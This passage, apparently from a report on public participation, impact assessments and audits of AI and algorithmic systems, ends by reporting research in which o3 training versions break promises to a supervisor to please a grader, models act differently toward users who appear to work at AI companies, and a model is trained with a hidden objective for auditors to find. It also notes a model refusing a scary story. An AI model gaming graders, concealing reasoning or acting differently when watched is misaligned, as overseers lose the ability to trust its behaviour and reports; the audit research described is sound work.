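The public's model also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, especially disability. Human raters slightly preferred Anthropic's model for harmlessness, by a barely statistically significant margin. Neither model leaned further toward liberals or conservatives than the other, but the public's model matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, apparently because it more often declined to give opinions.

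These are controlled comparisons, so they are good evidence that the written principles changed the model. They are weaker evidence that it did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. The public's model may not have done what the public wanted when it refused to write a very scary story about death, which Anthropic's model wrote when asked. The researchers connect the refusal with the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", but the people who voted for it may well have been thinking of a menacing machine, not ghost stories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that participants never saw examples of how a model might apply their words. Showing them some would have been a simple way to catch such mistakes.

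The experiment gave the public an unusually direct route into training. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects that let affected people influence AI and found that people mostly helped define the problem, evaluate the system or govern it, and much less often helped develop or train the model. But the model trained on the public's principles was for research. Anthropic used one of those principles, about respect for people with disabilities, in a model it released, and kept the power to decide whether to use the rest. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning to the model. Staff could still take public views into account in such a document, but they could no longer simply insert a sentence that had won a vote.

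### OpenAI asks about examples

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. It began seeking public input with pilot studies of about 1,000 people, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. Its fuller account that August, *Collective alignment* (2025), describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged specific answers instead of writing principles. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, and explained the rankings.

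To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to that document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on human preference data and admits that this probably affected how the ranker interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may come from that earlier training, and a different model might have produced a different figure from the same text. If OpenAI counted agreement one pair of answers at a time, choosing at random would have scored 50%.

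OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, the second method wouldn't scale to a million people, because a researcher can't read that many responses.

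The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI had reason not to adopt them all, because a participant may find one persuasive political message harmless, but the company also has to consider someone who generates a million of them. It says changes to the most fundamental rules were the least likely to be accepted. It did not ask the participants whether the new wording expressed what they meant, so it was no better placed than Anthropic to know.

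OpenAI's process was still internal in 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee may propose a change, that staff from several departments approve the final version, and that public feedback is one of several inputs. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". That is a reasonable goal for a company, but a citizens' group would be unlikely to choose it for a chatbot. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and its change history, so outsiders can see what changed, and it says that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice.

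Most developers gave the public less detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed behaviour document for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba as of November 2025. Critics can guess at the rules from a model's behaviour, but they have no text to propose amendments to.

### Choices that no counting rule can avoid

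Better mathematics can correct some of these problems, such as sensitivity to missing votes. Others remain under any counting rule, because someone must first decide whom to consult and which statements, prompts or factors to ask them about. The kidney network, for instance, consulted patients for years under rules that obscured the role of geography.

Contradictions are harder to deal with. The welfare agency's software can catch 170 frauds or wrongly flag only 280 people, but not both. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups, and the agency asks them to vote on three statements:

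| | Catch at least 170 frauds | Flag at most 280 honest people | Keep the present software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group's answers are consistent. Group 1 wants both targets and would buy better software to reach them, while the other two groups each give up one target. Yet two thirds of the public supports each statement, and the agency cannot follow all three. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when statements are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every mixture of consistent opinions, count all people equally, treat all statements alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

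The Polis score avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness. Each statement has one group firmly against it, so all three would score close to zero and the agency would receive no instructions. Something similar happened with Anthropic's public constitution. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the groups, so the document did not address the conflict. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and see this as a sign of common ground. They may be right, but a method that keeps only what everyone accepts will tend to produce an agreeable document and leave out the conflicts on which a developer most needs guidance. The researchers say they left any trade-offs between the principles to the model.

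Rankings have a similar limit. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The method must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, ignore other options when comparing two, and not simply follow one person. Arrow's result doesn't apply to the pairwise comparisons used for organs, because participants state how much more important one factor is than another. But combining their answers assumes that "three times as important" means the same to everyone who says it.

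Public input is still useful, because an official who sets a threshold alone faces the same conflicts and resolves them out of public view. But an organiser cannot claim to have just counted the votes. The agency could let the public make the trade-off itself by asking people to choose between whole packages, such as the strict and loose thresholds, instead of voting on separate wishes.

### How much power changed hands

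An organisation that consults people carefully may still keep all the power. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much of a decision a company or government has handed over:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which interprets the results as it likes |
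| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Produces a decision that the organisation cannot veto, if it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition is met, and binds |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

They place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, along with Meta's Community Forums, in which representative groups discuss the company's AI policies. By the same definitions, OpenAI's 2025 work and the public comparisons for organ weights also belong at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 with little extra effort by publishing its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements beforehand, and then using the result unless those criteria allowed a veto.

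The kidney rules of 2014 are harder to place on the scale, which was designed for processes in which participants are equal. Patients like Grawe who spoke at hearings only informed the decision. But patients, donors and their relatives must also hold at least a quarter of the seats on the network's board, whose votes change the rules for the whole country. These members can be outvoted, and the board isn't a representative sample of any group. In practice, the process still gave the people affected more power than either AI company did. Much of that power came from a law, reserved seats, public comment and published simulations, all ordinary tools of government.

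A higher level isn't always better. If Anthropic had bound itself to the public's constitution at level 3, it might have had to release a chatbot that refused to tell ghost stories. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, including whether participants were representative and well informed, whether they had time to deliberate, and whether the organisation can legally and technically bind itself. For behaviour documents, level 2 seems the right aim for now, because it lets a company correct a blunder, but only by rules it announced before seeing the answers. Someone outside the company would still have to check that it followed those rules.

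Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, shows why the scale needs both measurements. Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, put the board's rulings on individual posts at level 4 because they are regular and binding, although the board wasn't designed to represent the public. They put its advice on general policy at only level 1, and Meta still makes the final decision on the rules that apply to all posts.

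## Algorithmic impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects on people, preferably done before anyone uses it. It complements public input, which mostly concerns what the system should do. The body that wants to use the system usually writes the assessment. Assessments can help citizens who couldn't follow the code, because officials have to write down what the system is for and whom it might harm, but getting those officials to change the system is much harder.

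### The environmental model

The idea of an algorithmic impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the likely damage and the alternatives before starting any major project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a dam. The public can comment on a draft. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed" decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency can admit that a road will ruin a wetland and still build it.

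Much of the National Environmental Policy Act's force came from lawsuits. Opponents could sue over an environmental impact statement that ignored an obvious effect, and a judge could halt the project until the agency had addressed that effect. Delay costs money, so agencies had a reason to drop the worst plans early. That pressure has probably weakened since 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies about what a statement must cover.

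In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a similar procedure for automated decisions. Agencies would assess their own systems, let outside researchers examine them, take public comments, and face challenges to inadequate assessments. Canada introduced its own version the following year, and Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* compared it to assessments in environmental policy, privacy law and human rights. Canada kept the self-assessment and turned it into a points system. People can challenge decisions about themselves under the Canadian rules, but the rules don't include a public comment period or a way to challenge the assessment.

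### How Canada scores a system

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated systems that make or support decisions about people. (The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run.) A department fills it in when it starts designing the system and again before launch, then publishes the final results. Some questions measure risk, and others measure mitigation, meaning the precautions the department has taken:

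| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other precautions, such as audit trails and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The data a system uses can earn slightly more risk points than everything it might do to people's rights, health and income.

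The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more. For example, Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives 30 risk points to a model that helps manage unemployment-insurance claims and puts it at Level I. Those 30 points are 18% of the 169 available, while a score of 30% would have put the model at Level II.

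A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, or 62 of 77. A department that earned no points for consultation but full marks for everything else would have 67 points, or 87%, and would still get the deduction.

Suppose such a department has a system with a risk score of 88:

- Before the deduction, 88 out of 169 is 52%, which is Level III.
- The deduction is 15% of 88, or 13.2 points, which leaves 74.8.
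- After the deduction, 74.8 out of 169 is 44%, which is Level II.

The same thing happens to any system with a risk score from 87 to 99, and systems with scores from 129 to 149 fall from Level IV to Level III. The deduction is all or nothing, so a single point on a form that departments fill in themselves can decide the level. With 61 mitigation points, the department in the example would have stayed at Level III.

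### What a lower level changes

Under the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these are some of the duties at each level:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | One | One | Two |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
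| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department whose system drops from Level III to Level II no longer needs a person to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve the system. It doesn't need the courses or the published description either. It must still get an expert review, which the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at Levels II, III and IV. It must also still complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how the system affects different groups and covers characteristics such as age, disability and race as well as gender.

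The deduction has a sensible basis, because a well-protected system needs less supervision. But the precautions that earn the deduction may have little to do with the duties it removes. If the welfare agency de-identified its records and kept excellent audit trails, it would deserve credit for protecting privacy, but that would be a poor reason to let the software suspend a family's payments without a caseworker.

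A department can also get a lower impact level because it doesn't know enough about its system. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is strict on mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a precaution it can't confirm, but lenient on risk questions. Suppose the welfare agency's system would score 88 if the agency knew everything about it, but the vendor won't answer questions worth nine points. The agency enters the lowest options and scores 79, or 47%, which puts the system at Level II without any deduction. A careful department could find out more, since the directive requires it to secure the right to test software it buys, but the scoring gives it no incentive to do so.

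The level also reflects little of the choice that matters most to claimants, which is how many innocent people a department will accept flagging to catch one more offender. The risk questions cover subjects such as the kind of decision, how easily someone can reverse it and how sensitive the data are, but none of the published categories covers this choice. The agency could probably move from its strict threshold to its loose one, flag 550 more honest people, and keep the same score.

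The questionnaire makes departments state an objective by requiring their reasons for automating, the expected benefits and the performance targets. This is an improvement, because most of the American agencies that Brauneis and Goodman contacted had no record of even the problem their software was meant to solve. But a high score never prohibits a system, since Treasury Board ministers can approve even one rated Level IV.

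The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft amendments, addressed some of these weaknesses. Expert reviewers would have to read the assessment as well as examine the system, and departments would have to notify the public at every impact level. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the software, and use these records to correct problems. The records could show a pattern that no single claimant would notice. But the draft also removed the duty to release source code and the directive's section on the consequences of breaking its rules. General rules on public spending and compliance would presumably still apply, but a directive that doesn't mention sanctions is less of a deterrent.

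### What departments publish

By August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect, Canadian departments had published 22 assessments, according to Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all of them in *Bureaucratic Silences* and noted that few had completed assessments. They also cite a tracking project at Western University in Ontario, which found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. That is about 12, fewer than Kaye counted, perhaps because the project included different tools.

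These numbers don't prove that departments are breaking the rules on a large scale. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the assessment requirement to systems involved in decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A program that translates memos doesn't need an assessment, and neither does one still in testing. Of the systems on the register, 44% were in development and about 86% were for government staff rather than the public.

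A tool that only staff use can still affect the public. Canada's border agency uses Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk, and the tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers check the flags. They also searched the register for Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process visa applications and that immigration lawyers have criticised, and found no system under that name. An outsider can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 409 systems fall under the directive, and the entries, as Das and colleagues describe them, don't show this.

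The claims model with 30 points shows how the rules can leave people uninformed even when a department publishes its assessment. The model identifies claims that a recalculation probably wouldn't change, so that officers can spend their time on others. If a claimant asks about her file, an officer recalculates it, which is a fair safeguard for anyone who asks. But at Level I the 2023 rules didn't require the department to tell claimants that it used a model, so a claimant whose claim the model wrongly set aside might have had no reason to ask.

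Outsiders found more use in the assessment of a tool that the immigration department had built to sort applications from young people who wanted to work in Canada. Along with the questionnaire, the department published its Gender-based Analysis Plus report, which it had seldom released before. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who had criticised the assessment process, told Kaye he was surprised by the release. He and his colleagues learned from the report that travel history, requests for medical examinations and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

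Tao could use this information without knowing how the model combined the three factors. A lawyer whose client had waited longer than others could now ask whether the client's nationality was the reason. This is the kind of fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described, raised by someone who knows what to complain about. However, Tao got the information from a supporting document that earlier requests had mostly failed to obtain, not from the impact level. Nothing in Kaye's account suggests that the department changed the tool as a result.

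Canadian officials say the assessments have improved. IT staff wrote many of the early ones, and Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the process, told Kaye that people with purely technical backgrounds may be poorly prepared to judge effects on rights. Departments now more often involve lawyers and people who know the programme. Departments don't have to consult Deshaies's team, but he thinks those that do produce better assessments.

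### The European version

The EU's AI Act calls its version a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must complete one before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. So must companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

- how the organisation will use the system;
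- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The assessment has no points or levels, so an agency can't reduce its duties by collecting credits. The agency must send the results to a national regulator. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in a public EU database, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. A European lawyer in Tao's position would therefore probably find little in the database.

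The Act takes the objective largely as given. The organisation describes how it will use the system in line with its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. A welfare agency that buys a fraud model would start from the vendor's account of what the model is for. In similar circumstances, it may also rely on an existing assessment by the vendor. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require it, so consultation carries even less weight than in Canada, where it counts for ten points.

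The EU has postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, the best evidence of how such assessments work in Europe comes from governments that already do them.

### A register that says yes

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki started theirs in 2020, and the Netherlands now has a national one. The Dutch government says the national register will help society keep control of what the government does. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in an unnamed Dutch city. They chose Avola, a program that applies the written welfare rules to an applicant's details and recommends whether she qualifies to a caseworker, who makes the decision.

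Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, two for a municipal ombudsman who handles complaints against it, and two for organisations that campaign on digital rights and open government. Six of them drew on a large diagram of the system to show what the register had left out.

The city had carried out two assessments of Avola, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights. The register recorded each with the word "Yes", without the findings or the assessors' identities. The campaigners could not tell when the assessments took place or whether they covered the current version of the software.

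The city then let the researchers read the rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but the section on errors was poor. Asked how the city measured Avola's mistakes, officials had written that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which they could not know without counting them. An official told the researchers that the city lacked the expertise and money to do the assessment properly, and it hadn't had the capacity to involve citizens either.

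De Troya and colleagues describe how this might harm someone. Suppose a government database is out of date, Avola recommends refusing an applicant, and a busy caseworker agrees. The applicant complains, and her complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for her file. If the city treats every complaint separately and doesn't count errors, it may never notice that the same fault affects dozens of people. An ombudsman who asked for the paperwork would get the sentence about marginal errors. The scenario is hypothetical, and eight participants are too few to represent Dutch opinion. But the gaps in the paperwork are real, and anyone could have spotted the missing number.

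The ombudsman's staff were the least interested in the diagram. They cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked, and one said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". This matters for register design, because a claimant would learn more from the number of wrongful refusals last year than from the name of the software. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors examined a different city's register in 2024 and concluded that it wasn't clear whom the register was for.

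### Objections that don't fit the form

An agency could publish everything and still ignore what people say about it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) calls one way this happens the "legibility trap". Institutions have to document public participation, so they decide in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings and the topics raised. The record then has no place for the objections that would limit the institution most, especially a demand not to use the system at all, but officials can still truthfully report that they consulted people.

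Canada's questionnaire covers whom a department consulted, when, whether they raised concerns and how the department will deal with the feedback. If every claimant consulted about a fraud model said that the department shouldn't have one, the department could record a concern, describe its response and collect points that might help it qualify for a lower impact level.

Pandey and Saxena compared 22 documents from three places. In Allegheny County, they found records of six project meetings but no sign that affected families had attended. Their other cases are from policing.

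Detroit's police began adding facial recognition to a network of cameras in 2017, under a contract signed without public input or the city council's approval. Residents campaigned against it, and in September 2020 the council held hearings on extending the contract. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told members that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council approved the extension. One member, James Tate, said in explanation that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool.

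Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a claim about racial injustice into one more preference to weigh against others. Their evidence is too thin to support this. They rely on a local radio station's report of the meeting, which can't show what officials wrote down, and the council may have considered Petty's objection and simply voted the other way. The 2017 contract is better evidence, because the police had already been using the technology for about three years, and refusing a system is much easier than removing one.

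In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology, with an exception for "exigent circumstances". Petty objected that the police would define these circumstances themselves and that the council would approve extensions in closed session. Police can't always wait for a hearing in an emergency, but if they decide when the rule applies to them, following it is partly voluntary.

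Oakland, in California, gave outsiders more power. Residents had campaigned against a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. Under a later ordinance, the council must consider the commission's recommendation before a department can acquire surveillance technology. It must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that made a difference:

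1. the law allows the city to say no, and did so before any particular consultation began;
2. the commission is independent of the police;
3. the department has to justify the technology;
4. the department must report on its use every year.

Outsiders changed which technologies Oakland could use. With the support of its Privacy Advisory Commission, the city banned its departments from using facial recognition in 2019 and predictive policing software in 2021. Commissioners didn't need engineering expertise to decide that the police shouldn't scan faces in a crowd.

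The commission still depended on the police for information. It had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena see this as the trap reappearing in another place. A simpler description is that the police weren't complying with the law, and nine unpaid people couldn't make them. Funding for staff would help under either description. Three American cases chosen for their differences can't show that the trap is a general feature of government, but they suggest what to look for elsewhere.

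Under the Oakland approach, the welfare agency would write an assessment before signing the contract and take it to a body that includes claimants. Elected officials would then have to approve the objective and the threshold in public, and could refuse. The assessment might be no longer than Canada's, but it would matter more because someone outside the agency would read it before the agency was committed.

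### Amsterdam stops its fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, hoping it would be fairer than caseworkers' judgement. According to a 2025 reconstruction by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the developers excluded nationality, gender and age, chose a type of model that people could inspect, and tested it for bias. They also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the whole idea.

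In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data, and the difference shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. It was now biased against Dutch nationals and women, wrongly flagging them more often. It also recommended more investigations than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed one. The city abandoned the model that November.

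Claimants had asked the city not to use the model, but the city ran the trial anyway and ended the project because of the results. If the results had been good, it might well have gone ahead despite the same objection. In that respect the case supports Pandey and Saxena, since officials could act on a measured failure more easily than on the argument that they shouldn't be scoring poor people at all. Still, the council's opposition may have made politicians more willing to stop once they saw the results, and it is hard to separate the effect of the opposition from that of the results.

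### The case for ticking boxes

A more modest defence of assessments is that they discipline the agency even if the public never reads them, and Amsterdam is also the best evidence for this. De Troya and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who called algorithm registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". To fill one in, an organisation has to find out which systems it has, identify their risks and check that someone is managing them. An official who has to write down a performance target may also discover that nobody has chosen one.

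Algorithmic impact assessments can inform the elected politicians who connect voters to the software, even if no voter sees the assessments. In the city that uses Avola, the staff who write the assessments report the results to the aldermen, the politicians who run the city's departments, and the aldermen approve or reject the system.

An agency is unlikely to restrain itself because of an assessment question it can leave unanswered. Amsterdam measured its model's mistakes on real applications before committing to it, which produced a figure that was hard to dismiss. The officials who assessed Avola were asked directly about errors and answered without giving a number, and the city used the system anyway. An alderman could have prevented that, without knowing how the software works, by refusing to approve any system until its assessment included an error rate.

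## Auditors and other checkers acting for the public

An alderman who insists on an error rate still has to trust whoever calculated it. If the department that wants the system produced the figure, he would do well to have an outsider check it. But he can't repeat the outsider's work either, so he needs some other reason to believe her. Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for trusting a speaker, such as a penalty for lying, apply to auditors as much as to vendors, and financial auditing shows how hard these conditions are to meet.

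### What makes an audit worth believing

Shareholders can't count the stock in a company's warehouses, so an accountant checks the company's books for them against published accounting rules. The company has to show her its invoices and contracts, and she isn't allowed to own its shares. Her opinion appears in the annual report, and directors who deceive her can go to prison. An audit of an AI system needs the same things: a stated standard, access, independence, publication and a penalty. These work poorly alone, since even an independent auditor with full access does little for the public if only the company reads her report.

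Independence is a persistent problem in financial auditing because companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

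An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone checks their work. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less, which benefited residents even if they didn't know how to measure pollution.

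### New York City audits hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of compulsory audits for algorithms. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws to require an independent bias audit. The city passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days beforehand. Fines start at $500.

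The auditor calculates what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group it selects most often to get the impact ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although someone might sue the employer under other laws.

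*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also lets employers leave out some past data, such as a particular period, as long as they disclose the choice. Suppose an employer has two years of records:

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Second year | 160 of 400 (40%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 0.95 |
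| Both years | 360 of 800 (45%) | 272 of 800 (34%) | 0.76 |

If the audit covers only the second year, the employer can publish 0.95. The employer may have a good reason to leave out the first year, such as a new version of the software, but a job applicant would have to notice the dates to question the choice. The law also leaves auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

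The ratio tests only one constraint on the tool, not its purpose. Software that chose applicants by coin toss would score close to 1.0 in a large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. The required calculation also leaves out age and disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic coverage and data reliability among the problems they met. They run a firm that sells such audits, so they have an interest in broader ones, but the omissions can be confirmed by reading the rules.

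### What an employer's silence means

Few employers published any of the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The researchers couldn't tell whether this was mass disobedience, though it looks like it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things. An employer that published nothing might have no such software, or might have a recruiter who treats the score as one consideration among several. It might also have received an embarrassing audit and then decided that the law didn't apply, or it might be breaking the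 law.

The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers had tools that the law covered, but 9% if 200 did. Outsiders using Canada's register of AI systems also lack the total they would need to calculate a compliance rate. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file a short declaration that either links to an audit or states why the law doesn't require one. An inspector can check a declaration and punish the employer if it is false, but she has nothing to check when an employer files nothing.

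Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little to look for violations itself and has promised to adopt most of his recommendations. Complaints were unlikely to make up for this, because an applicant who never saw a notice, like a patient whom the hospital software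 passed over, wouldn't know she had anything to complain about.

Still, the comptroller's review is encouraging in one respect. His staff could expose the department's failure by comparing what two sets of inspectors found at the same companies, without having to understand any hiring model. The staff also answered to an official whom voters elect and can remove.

### The objective a developer writes and the one a model learns

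Auditors of hiring software can at least count whom it selects, but auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also have to ask whether a model has learned the objective its developer wrote down. Developers publish behaviour documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but much of training consists of adjusting the model to score better on tasks marked by an automated grader. A model trained this way might learn to be honest, as its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader is likely to reward, and it would behave the same in either case as long as the grader rewards honesty.

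Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that had included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. They broke the promise this often:

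| Version | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader much more closely. The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because that copy kept its promise nine times out of ten while believing the company's leaders wanted the task finished. An auditor who tested only that copy would have praised its honesty. Højmark and colleagues also tested a smaller model trained to cheat on tests, and found it more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes as the ordinary version.

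The experiment doesn't show that the o3 model OpenAI released behaves this way, since the versions studied had no safety training and the strength of the trend varied across tests. But it is good evidence that a learned objective can differ from the written one, and that more training can increase the difference. It also casts doubt on audits that rely on test scores, because a model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards will probably do well on tests of good behaviour.

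*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports a finding by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes stated in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method of oversight can yet fully replace reading that reasoning. These findings make it less likely that reviewers could use a model's written reasoning much as judges use an agency's record, as Caputo hopes.

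Better access may help auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. With only four teams and one planted objective, the study is weak evidence, but it suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access may miss a hidden objective.

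### An evaluator inside the company

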